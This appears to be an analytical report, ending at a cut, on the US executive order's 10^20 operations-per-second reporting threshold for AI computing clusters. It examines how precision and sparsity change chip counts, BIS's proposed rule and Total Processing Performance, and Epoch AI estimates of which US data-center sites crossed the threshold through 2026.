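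The number of chips needed to reach the threshold varies with the precision and sparsity assumed, by a factor of four for the H100 and eight or more for the Blackwell chips. Newer chips lower the number needed, but they also widen this range because makers have concentrated on speeding up the shortest number formats. From the B200 to Rubin, Nvidia raised dense 16-bit speed by 78% and almost quadrupled dense 4-bit speed.

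The H100 comes in several versions. The table uses the SXM version, which is the usual one in large training clusters. The NVL and PCIe versions are slower. At dense 16-bit speed, reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 120,000 of the NVL version, or about 132,000 of the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot.

The choice of precision affected both whether an owner had to report a cluster and the figure given for its total computing power, which the report had to include. Two companies with identical H100 clusters could have reported figures that differed by a factor of four, and officials could not have compared them without knowing the precision used for each.

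### The case of Colossus

The precision mattered for at least one cluster. Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, reportedly had 100,000 H100s when it started operating in 2024, while the interim definition was in force.

- At dense 16-bit speed, 100,000 chips at 989.5 trillion operations per second each make 9.9 × 10^19. Colossus was about 1% below the threshold. Another 133 eight-chip servers would have put it over.
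- At dense 8-bit speed, the total is 1.98 × 10^20, almost twice the threshold.
- At 8 bits with sparsity, it is 3.96 × 10^20.

The first of these results is too close to rely on. The reported size is a round number, and a true count of 101,100 chips would reverse the answer. Using the early H100 data sheet could also reverse it. That sheet gives the 16-bit speed as a round 2,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or 1,000 trillion without. Without sparsity, 100,000 chips would therefore have a capacity of exactly 10^20. That meets the order's condition if 10^20 means "at least 10^20", but the proposed rule required more than 10^20.

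By June 2025, when the order had already been revoked, the Colossus fleet had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. If all these machines formed one cluster, its dense 16-bit capacity was about 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second, well over the order's threshold on any reading.

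The total for a mixed fleet like this depends on the precision used, because the GB200 can do 4-bit arithmetic and the older chips can't. Counting every chip at 8 bits gives 5.5 × 10^20 operations per second. Counting each chip at its fastest dense speed gives 7.0 × 10^20, but this adds 4-bit operations on the GB200s to 8-bit operations on the older chips. IFP used the 8-bit speed for every chip and found that the older chips supplied over 70% of the fleet's computing power. Using the 4-bit speed for the GB200s lowers the older chips' share to 57%.

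### "Integer or floating-point operations"

The capacity condition counts "integer or floating-point operations per second". Lawyers summarizing the order tended to shorten this. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm commentary by Harned, gives the capacity as "10^20 FLOPs", which omits integer operations and turns a speed into a total. A cluster at the threshold could perform that many operations in one second.

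A chip has separate integer and floating-point speeds, and the order's "or" leaves open three ways to count them. The owner could use the higher speed, add the two, or count only the kind that developers use for training, normally floating-point. The table shows the fastest dense speeds in each generation, in trillions of operations per second, and the number of chips needed to reach the threshold under each method.

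| Chip | Floating-point speed | Integer speed | Chips needed, floating-point only | Chips needed, higher speed | Chips needed, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 624 (8-bit) | 321,000 | 160,000 | 107,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 50,500 | 50,500 | 25,300 |
| B200 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 4,500 (8-bit) | 11,100 | 11,100 | 7,410 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | about 190 (8-bit) | 7,410 | 7,410 | 7,310 |

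Adding the integer and floating-point speeds is the weakest reading. The same Tensor Cores do both kinds of arithmetic, so a chip running at full speed on integers has no capacity left for floating-point numbers. The hardware could never reach the combined speed, which makes it an odd "theoretical maximum". Adding does make sense for the order's model threshold, which also refers to "integer or floating-point operations". That threshold counts total operations, and a training run can do some of each kind over several weeks. The drafters may simply have carried the wording over to the cluster threshold.

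Using the higher of a chip's integer and floating-point speeds fits the word "maximum" best. For the H100, the leading chip when the order came out, this gives the same result as counting only floating-point operations. The choice mattered mainly for the A100, whose integer speed is twice its floating-point speed.

The number of A100 chips needed to reach the threshold could even depend on the edition of Nvidia's data sheet. An earlier edition lists 4-bit integer performance of 1,248 trillion operations per second dense and 2,496 trillion with sparsity, while the later one lists nothing below 8 bits. If an owner took "theoretical maximum" literally and included sparsity, the threshold would be 40,100 chips by the earlier sheet and 80,100 by the later one.

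Including integer operations in the order's definition turned out to be harmless but hardly necessary. Sastry and colleagues thought a move to integer formats was possible, but Nvidia's newer hardware offers little support for it. The B300 does 8-bit integer operations at about 4% of the B200's speed, and the preliminary figure for Rubin, 250 trillion per second, is only slightly higher than the B300's.

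### What "for training AI" rules out

The words "for training AI" at the end of the condition can be read as limiting the calculations or chips that count, or the owners who have to report.

If the words "for training AI" limit the calculation, an owner should count only speeds available in training. This excludes sparsity, for the reason Clark gives. It also excludes most integer arithmetic, since developers use 8-bit integers mainly for inference, which means running a trained model. They convert the model's weights to a shorter format so that it uses less memory and responds faster. Rounding errors matter less at that stage because they don't build up over many thousands of training steps.

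If the words "for training AI" limit which chips count, they exclude hardware that is impractical for training large models, such as chips designed only for inference and the general-purpose processors in every server. Any chip that can train would count at its maximum speed, even if that speed is of no use in training.

The third possibility is that the words "for training AI" limit the definition to clusters whose owners use them for training, so a company running finished models on 60,000 H100s would have nothing to report. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the condition, because "theoretical maximum computing capacity" describes hardware, which is the same whatever its owner runs on it. A company could also switch such a cluster to training without buying anything, and officials would have wanted to know about that in advance.

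"For training AI" seems best read as limiting which calculations count, because that reading leaves no word redundant. The "theoretical maximum" is then the highest speed on the data sheet among formats that people actually train in. For the H100, that is the dense 8-bit speed, which gives a threshold of about 50,500 chips, provided that people were really training in 8-bit. Clark assumed 8-bit training in his estimate because "various frontier labs", including the start-up Inflection, had already done it.

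Awkwardly, this reading means that a cluster can cross the threshold without any change to its machines, because the scope of the condition depends on the state of the art. For example, 15,000 B200s have a capacity of 6.75 × 10^19 operations per second at 8 bits and 1.35 × 10^20 at 4 bits. A company that owned them would have to report once 4-bit training became practical, even if it had no plans to try it.

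Nvidia's labels don't settle which speed to count. Slides by two of its engineers, Tirumala and Wong (2024), give the same GB200 rack two speeds, "Training 720 PFLOPs" and "Inference 1,440 PFLOPs", where a PFLOP is 10^15 operations per second. Reaching 10^20 takes 139 racks at the first speed and 70 at the second. But 720 is both the rack's 8-bit speed with sparsity and its 4-bit speed without it. Without sparsity, the rack does 360 at 8 bits and 180 at 16 bits, so reaching 10^20 would take 278 or 556 racks. For Rubin, Nvidia's data sheet lists separate speeds for 4-bit training and 4-bit inference. The training speed is dense and its label matches the order's wording, but few developers may be able to use that speed.

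### Which precisions developers train in

A training run uses more than one numerical precision. As Nvidia explains, developers use "mixed precision", with 16-bit numbers for the heaviest calculations and 32-bit numbers where errors would do more damage. Eight-bit training works similarly. Ericsson (2025), in *the state of fp8 training*, describes a path in which the software converts 16-bit values to 8 bits, scales them to fit the narrower 8-bit range, multiplies them, adds up the products at 32 bits and converts the result back, often to 16 bits. The main copy of the weights can stay at 16 or 32 bits throughout. People call a run "8-bit" when its large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the operations, use 8-bit numbers.

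The best survey of actual practice is Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and published code for the formats used in training, and could identify them for 272 of 837 notable models. The method got 8 wrong when checked against 194 hand-labeled entries. Both 16-bit formats were used in about half of new models roughly three years after their introduction and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was near the end of its cycle and 8-bit training was emerging. If the pattern holds, 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit training.

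The survey's main weakness is that leading developers publish the least. Epoch AI could not determine the format for many of the best-known recent models, and notes that early adopters of new formats tend to be near the frontier. Its figures therefore probably understate how common 8-bit training is among the few companies that could own a cluster of this size.

IFP's December 2025 analysis supports that suspicion. IFP calls 8-bit floating-point the leading training format, but also says that 8-bit training is still in early adoption and most models use 16 bits. These statements can both be true if the first is about the leading companies and the second is about notable models in general. IFP knew of no flagship model trained at 4 bits. Google and Anthropic relied on Google's and Amazon's chips, which didn't support 4-bit training. OpenAI, xAI and Meta had Nvidia chips that did, but industry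 experts told IFP that companies were not yet using the extra speed to train. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, used 4-bit numbers in a mixed form that still needed the chip's 8-bit circuits for arithmetic.

The delay has technical causes. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) found that training was consistently unstable in a family of new low-precision formats, but also found ways to reduce the instability. Nvidia is more optimistic about its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. Its *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares NVFP4 and two 8-bit methods with ordinary 16-bit training, over runs of several hundred billion tokens (words or parts of words). Nvidia has an interest in the result, since its newest chips run fastest in NVFP4.

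Nvidia's own measurements also show how much theoretical peak can differ from useful speed. The company trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on GB200 chips at several precisions. The percentages below give the measured speeds as a share of the chip's dense theoretical peak at each precision.

| Precision | Measured speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Theoretical peak | Utilization |
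|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,165 | 2,500 | 47% |
| 8-bit | 1,547 | 5,000 | 31% |
| 4-bit | 1,850 | 10,000 | 19% |

Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the theoretical peak, but this run got only 1.59 times as fast, partly because the "4-bit" run kept the model's last four layers at 16 bits. A larger model might speed up more. But under a threshold based on 4-bit peak speed, 10,000 GB200s would count as equal to 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, and these results give no evidence that the GB200s could train a model anywhere near as quickly as the H100s.

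So 16-bit precision was the conventional choice in 2023, and 8-bit was already defensible. By 2025, 8-bit speed had become the better guide to what a leading developer's cluster could do. Four-bit speed had not, although Nvidia's specifications for Rubin now list 4-bit training ahead of 8-bit and 16-bit.

### What the proposed rule settled

BIS addressed some of this in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024. The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum "greater than" 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Under an accompanying note, one multiply-accumulate would count as two operations.

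Excluding sparsity removes two of the five columns in the table of chip counts. For the H100 it rules out the lowest count, 25,300, and leaves 50,500 and 101,000. For the B200 it rules out 5,560 and leaves a range from 11,100 to 44,400.

Chips do a multiplication and an addition as a single step. Without the note on multiply-accumulates, an owner could have counted that step as one operation instead of two, halving the cluster's calculated capacity. A cluster would then have needed 202,000 H100s at dense 16-bit speed to reach the threshold. BIS described its method as the industry convention, and Nvidia's published speeds already follow it, as the A100 calculation shows, so owners would not have needed to adjust the data-sheet figures.

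The draft also treated the kinds of operation more loosely. It referred to "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", which makes the two kinds only examples, so a chip that used some other number system would still be covered. The wording still leaves unclear whether to take the higher of the two speeds or their sum.

BIS also did not specify a precision. One could argue that it left this out on purpose. Its staff evidently knew data sheets well enough to exclude sparsity, which inflates performance figures, but they did not restrict precision, which can inflate them too. That suggests an owner should use the chip's fastest dense speed in any format. The words "for AI training" suggest instead that the speed should be measured in a format developers train in. A cluster would reach the threshold with 50,500 H100s under either reading, but with 7,410 B300s under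 the first and 22,200 under the second.

Unlike the order, the draft defines "training", as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. The definition makes training harder to separate from inference, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce large numbers of answers to learn from, and producing an answer is the same calculation as inference. A developer could generate those answers in a number format too coarse for the rest of training. On a strict reading, the chip's inference speeds would then also be speeds "for AI training".

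### Total Processing Performance

BIS already had a measure that accounts for precision, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which it uses to decide which chips need an export license. As IFP explains, TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. The speed is conventionally given in trillions of operations per second.

For the H100, the dense calculation gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The speed doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so it no longer matters which line of the data sheet one uses. According to IFP, the result is almost ten times the current export-control threshold.

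A cluster threshold could have worked the same way. If BIS had meant 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, the equivalent threshold would have been a combined TPP of 1.6 billion. Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, had 1.58 billion, so it would have been just below the threshold at any precision. If BIS had meant 8 bits, the threshold would have been 0.8 billion and Colossus would have been well above it. Officials would still have had to pick a reference precision, but the same one would have applied to everybody.

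The method works less well for the newest chips. The table gives TPP by format, using dense speeds.

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Up to the B200, each halving of the number of bits exactly doubled the speed. The B300 breaks this pattern at 4 bits, and Rubin breaks it between 16 bits and 8. For these chips, TPP therefore depends on the number format, though less than raw speed does. Rubin's TPP varies by a factor of 2.2 across formats, while its dense speed varies by a factor of almost nine.

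A more basic objection, from IFP, is that TPP treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable once they are multiplied by their bit lengths, when for many AI tasks they aren't. By its highest TPP, one B300 equals 3.4 H200s, but if companies train at 8 bits on both chips, it equals 2.3. IFP therefore used 8-bit speeds for its main comparisons and gave 4-bit results alongside them.

### The industry's request for one method

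Two trade associations that commented on BIS's proposed rule asked for a consistent way to measure computing power. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted "relative consistency for measuring and reporting compute", and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) pointed out that there are several methods, each with its own advantages. Both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies.

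The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* explains how to count the operations used to train a model. Its first principle is to treat all operations equally, whatever their precision, on the ground that their total number is the main driver of a model's capabilities. It allows developers to calculate the total from the model's design or to multiply the chip-days used by the chip's peak speed. It excludes abandoned versions of the model and calculations repeated only to save memory, and it accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

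Most of this does not apply to a cluster. An idle cluster has no repeated calculations or abandoned versions to leave out, and its theoretical peak is the same whatever its owner trains. SIIA explicitly recommended the principles for "determining which models are in scope for reporting". CCIA put its request under a heading that covered both thresholds, but the method it cited covers only the one for models.

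The Forum's first principle, that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, could carry over, but it conflicts with TPP, which counts the 8-bit operation half as much. BIS's proposed cluster test also gave every operation equal weight, so BIS would have used opposite conventions for exported chips and domestic clusters. One argument for the difference is that officials wanted to know about clusters because of the models they could produce, and the 10^26 model threshold does not depend on precision. If 8-bit operations count in full toward a model's total, it makes sense to rate the cluster at 8 bits too.

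But equal weight doesn't by itself produce a number for a cluster. A developer can add up the operations in a finished training run because they have already been done, in known formats. A cluster could do 10^20 operations per second in one format and half as many in another, and the principle doesn't specify which to count. The Forum's second method has the same gap, because "peak operations" also depend on the format. Neither trade association asked BIS to name a precision for clusters.

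## How many companies and sites met the definition

In data collected by Epoch AI, no known US site was over the threshold when Biden signed the order. When Trump revoked it, six were over at 8-bit precision and none at 16-bit. By June 2026, 23 were over even at 16-bit precision. The number of companies with something to report can be very different from the number of qualifying clusters, because one company may own several. BIS published a rough estimate of the number of companies. The number of clusters actually reported can differ too, because an owner may overlook or misread the duty to report. No public count of reported clusters appears to exist.

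### BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies

In the September 2024 Federal Register notice that set out the proposed rule, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" then exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all of them were well-resourced technology companies.

The estimate covers both thresholds together, so it doesn't show how many companies BIS expected to report a cluster. It also counts each company once, however many clusters the company owns.

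The range is wide because BIS didn't need a precise number. US agencies have to analyze how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, unless they certify that it won't significantly affect many of them. The notice puts the upper limits for a small business at $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. No company of that size could buy a cluster near the threshold, so BIS could certify the rule whether the true number was 2 or 12. Its only supporting source was an Epoch AI article about large models, not clusters, which it cited for the point that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

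BIS probably knew more than the range suggests. In January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models, and the notice refers to companies that had completed it. But section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. BIS also evidently expected some companies to report, because it estimated that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies.

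Even the survey answers might not have given BIS a full count of clusters. BIS chose the recipients for their models, so it may have missed a cloud company that had a large cluster but no models of its own.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures large sites

Epoch AI has two datasets that bear on the question. The older one, *GPU clusters*, is the basis for the study *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from 2019 to early 2025. A language model then extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also took systems from existing lists such as the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers.

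Each entry has a status, such as operational or planned, and a rating of how certain the researchers are that the system exists roughly as described. They analyzed 470 of their 825 entries. The excluded entries included 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates and 15 rated below "likely" for certainty.

The older dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's cloud capacity, but less than 4% of Google's own chips and none of Apple's capacity. Epoch AI no longer recommends the dataset and refers readers to a newer database of AI data centers.

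Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff estimate the size of a data center in the newer database when its owner hasn't disclosed the number of chips:

1. They count the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove.
2. From the heat they work out how much power the computers can draw.
3. They infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner was buying at the time.
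4. They divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server, to get the number of chips.

Epoch AI staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of a site's computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure, or 1.3 for sites that were the largest of their time.

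The newer database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). It started with 13 large US sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now has 99 worldwide. Totals from different editions are hard to compare because part of any increase comes from better searching. The counts below therefore all use the June 2026 edition, which gives the history of each site.

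### Sites over the threshold, by date

Epoch AI measures each site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its total speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents if speed is measured at 8 bits and about 101,000 if it is measured at 16 bits, assuming a site's chips are half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

The table counts operational US sites. The first row rests on the older dataset and the others on the newer one.

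| Date | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | Known owners of the 8-bit sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 (order signed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 September 2024 (proposed rule) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 January 2025 (order revoked) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 31 December 2025 | 11 | 20 | 6 |
| 11 June 2026 | 23 | 31 | 8 |

The order was issued in October 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as the leading machine in mid-2023, with 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. A year later the leader was a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, with 2.43 × 10^19. Doubling that figure to convert it to 8-bit arithmetic gives 4.9 × 10^19, less than half the threshold.

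The researchers could have missed a larger cluster, but probably not one built from H100s. Such a cluster would have needed at least 50,500 chips in one place to meet the definition, about a tenth of the roughly 500,000 that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023. Google is harder to rule out because the older dataset includes so few of its chips. The newer database lists a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, more than three times the size of the Meta cluster that was the largest in the older dataset in June.

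In September 2024, Papillion and xAI's Colossus were the two sites over the threshold at 8 bits. Colossus was about 1% short at 16 bits. A third site, Google's in New Albany, Ohio, appears in the data two days after BIS published the proposed rule. But the dates are typically accurate only to within six months, and several Google sites were already large when the database first recorded them, so the counts for 2024 and early 2025 may be too low.

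In January 2025, the six sites were Papillion, Colossus, New Albany, Google's Omaha site, a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a building in Virginia. Epoch AI doesn't name the owner of the chips in the Virginia building. No site was over the threshold at 16 bits until Colossus doubled in size on 17 February, four weeks after the revocation.

However, these counts include only chips already running, and the order also covered anyone acquiring or developing a cluster. Five US sites were over the 16-bit threshold within six months of the revocation: Colossus, Microsoft's Project Osmium, Google's New Albany, and Amazon's sites in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. Building at that scale takes longer than six months, so the four owners were almost certainly developing these clusters while the order was in force. At 8 bits, 13 sites were over the threshold by the same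 date. The number of clusters that owners should have reported by January 2025 was therefore probably well above zero at either precision.

In June 2026, Google had seven of the 23 sites over the threshold at 16 bits, Meta and Microsoft had four each, Amazon had three, and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) had two. CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Oracle, which rent out computing, had one each. The number of sites had grown much faster than the number of companies, which at eight was still within the range that BIS had given almost two years earlier.

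Errors in the size estimates could change the June 2026 total, but not drastically. Six of the 23 sites exceed the 16-bit threshold by less than a factor of 1.5, and four other sites fall short of it by less than that. Errors of that size, all in the same direction, would lower the total to 17 or raise it to 27. The same calculation at 8 bits gives a range of 27 to 35.

Missing sites are a bigger problem. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the record-holders, but by June 2026 a site with only 13% of the largest one's capacity could be over the 16-bit threshold. The edition behind these counts covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. The remaining 15 million H100-equivalents would be enough for almost 150 sites of exactly the threshold size, although much of that capacity must be abroad or in smaller sites. One known candidate is Tesla's Cortex cluster in Texas, which has about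 66,000 H100-equivalents according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, a list of chip counts from public sources. That is over the threshold at 8 bits, but Cortex isn't on Epoch AI's June list.

A count of US sites also leaves out US companies' clusters abroad. The proposed rule would have covered the foreign branches of US companies, so it might have applied to Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, which had 84,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026.

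These counts include data centers that were large enough, whether or not they met the rest of the definition. Epoch AI points out that a company might not use a data center as one training cluster, even if a network joins all its servers. The order required only that the machines be connected, not that their owners use them together, but the database doesn't record how fast the connections are.

### How quickly a fixed threshold catches up

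*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025 (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), which means it doubled about every nine months. Each year, owners bought 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. The performance of companies' machines grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. In March 2025 the largest known government or university machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance, or about 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. No known machine owned by a government or university had reached the threshold.

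With steady growth, the time a machine of a given size takes to reach a fixed threshold is:

years = log(threshold ÷ present size) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

When Biden signed the order, the largest known machine had about a seventh of the threshold performance at 16-bit precision. If the leading machine's performance had grown 2.5 times a year, it would have reached the threshold 2.1 years later, in about December 2025, but Colossus reached it ten months before that.

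By the same formula, if the whole field grows at the same pace, machines with a tenth of the leader's performance reach the threshold 2.5 years after the leader does, and machines with 1% of its performance reach it after five years. One percent is also the study's minimum for a new machine to count as an AI supercomputer. A fixed threshold therefore goes from covering only the world's largest machine to covering every new machine the study would include in about five years. Starting from Colossus's 1.98 × 10^20 operations per second in March 2025, this would happen around the middle of 2029.

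More recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from August 2024 to mid-2026, doubling every seven months. This rate is less certain because it rests on ten record-holders, and simulations of the likely errors gave factors from 2.3 to 5.1 a year. At a factor of 3.3 a year, sites a tenth of the leader's size cross the threshold 1.9 years after it, rather than 2.5. The 16-bit count in the table rose from 0 to 23 in less than 17 months.

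A threshold that started at 10^20 in October 2023 and grew by a factor of 2.5 each year would have reached about 1.7 × 10^21 by the end of November 2026. It would have covered the two largest sites in Epoch AI's database if performance were measured at 8-bit precision, and none at 16-bit precision.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites in late November 2026, and each site's capacity as a multiple of the order's threshold. The 16-bit column again assumes half the 8-bit speed.

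| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 at 16 bits | Multiple of 10^20 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

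Elon Musk said in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, which the State of AI Report lists as deployed. At Nvidia's dense speeds, these chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits and 2.75 × 10^21 at 8 bits, within about 6% of Epoch AI's later estimate. At 4 bits they could perform 7.7 × 10^21, or 77 times the threshold.

The sources disagree more about Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, lists over 300,000 B300 chips as operating there by 1 November. The State of AI Report, whose data end a month earlier, lists at least 131,000 chips as still being installed, because Oracle had said only that it delivered that many between June and August. The order didn't require a cluster to be running, so whether the chips were operating or still being installed would hardly have mattered. If the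 131,000 chips are GB200s or GB300s, they alone have more than three times the threshold capacity at 16 bits.

Epoch AI's figures for individual sites can change a lot. The June edition put Lake Mariner, in New York State, at about 110,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, just over the 16-bit threshold. By October the figure was 59,000, well under the threshold, and new chips raised it to 293,000 on the last day of that month. The estimates for Prometheus have also had large revisions, but all the recent ones are several times the threshold.

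The cost and power needs of a site at the threshold size help explain why so few companies own so many of the sites. According to the same log, Meta's site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the 16-bit threshold, before it grew to 134,000 in October 2026. At the smaller size, it had an estimated cost of $3.3 billion, and its computers could draw 87 megawatts.

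Los Lunas and another Meta site, in Aiken, South Carolina, are recent additions to the sites over the threshold at 16 bits. Neither was on the June list. In June, Epoch AI expected five more US sites to pass 101,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. If they did, the 16-bit total is now about 30. The June list also had other large sites under construction with no chips running. The biggest was Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, which Epoch AI expected to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

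## Whether the threshold caught the right clusters

The Biden administration wanted to know about clusters that could train the most powerful AI models. The interim definition could miss some of these clusters, or include others that nobody would use for training. Most published criticism concerns the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations for models, and only part of that criticism applies to hardware.

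### Smaller clusters and longer runs

No speed threshold can strictly separate clusters that could train a reportable model from those that couldn't, because even a slow cluster reaches 10^26 operations eventually. The time it needs is:

days = 10^26 ÷ (theoretical peak × utilization × 86,400)

The last number in the formula is the number of seconds in a day. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold needs about 29 days, rather than the twelve it needs at full theoretical peak, and a cluster a tenth as large needs about 290. The table applies the formula to five clusters, using 16-bit speeds and 40% utilization.

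| Cluster | Theoretical peak (OP/s) | Share of threshold | Days to reach 10^26 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^20 | 100% | 29 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 60,000 H100s | 5.9 × 10^19 | 59% | 49 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 24% | 119 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 1.4 × 10^19 | 14% | 201 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
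| 25,000 A100s | 7.8 × 10^18 | 8% | 371 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The second row shows the cluster that Heim and colleagues thought could train a reportable model in 90 days. Its capacity is well below the threshold at 16-bit precision but above it at 8-bit. Meta's cluster, the largest known in mid-2024, could have reached 10^26 operations in about four months with less than a quarter of the threshold capacity. The order's two thresholds match only if a training run lasts about a month. For a 90-day run, the matching capacity would have been about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 32,500 H100s.

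In January 2025, six US sites were over the threshold only if their chips were rated at 8 bits. Even at 16-bit speeds and 40% utilization, each could have reached 10^26 operations within 58 days if the whole site had run a single job. An owner that rated its chips at 16 bits could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

The 25,000 A100s in the last row are a harder case. They would need just over a year, which is close to the longest run that makes sense, because training methods keep improving and a developer has to choose most of its methods at the start. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. At that rate, a developer who starts L months before a deadline can perform operations in proportion to L, but each operation is only 2^(−L/9) times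 as effective as it would be with the newest methods. The product of these two quantities is largest when L is 9 ÷ ln 2, or 13 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later. If methods improve faster, with a doubling every six months, the limit drops to under nine months, which rules out the A100 cluster but not Meta's.

The A100 cluster could still have trained an important model. In 90 days it would perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the leading models of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Excluding the cluster was at least consistent with the order's reporting requirement for models, which also excluded models trained with that much compute because its drafters aimed at models larger than any that existed.

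Epoch AI's data mostly support Heim and colleagues' view that the threshold would still identify the relevant companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI were almost certainly building clusters over the 16-bit threshold when the order ended. The threshold was less useful for identifying developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the eight companies that owned sites over the 16-bit threshold in June 2026. Both have relied on partners' clusters. Heim and colleagues list Microsoft as OpenAI's partner, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

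The model duty filled much of this gap, since it also covered developers that rented their chips. It did not fill the gap for foreign customers of US cloud companies, because the cloud companies had to report those customers' training runs only if the cluster met the cluster test. Four months on a cluster like Meta's would have been enough for 10^26 operations, but the order's own terms would not have required the cloud company to report the run.

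The order also left a gap in biology, because it had no lower cluster threshold to match its limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At 40% utilization, about 100 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in a month, while a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 42 minutes.

A cluster threshold low enough to match would have been impractical, because it would have covered many ordinary university and company systems. *Training Compute Thresholds* raises a similar doubt about the biological threshold for models. Specialized biology tools generally use about a hundredth as much computing power as general-purpose models, so a rule based on computing power could apply to many developers. A list of very large clusters could not show who was able to train such models, whatever the right limit for them.

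### Computing power as a proxy for risk

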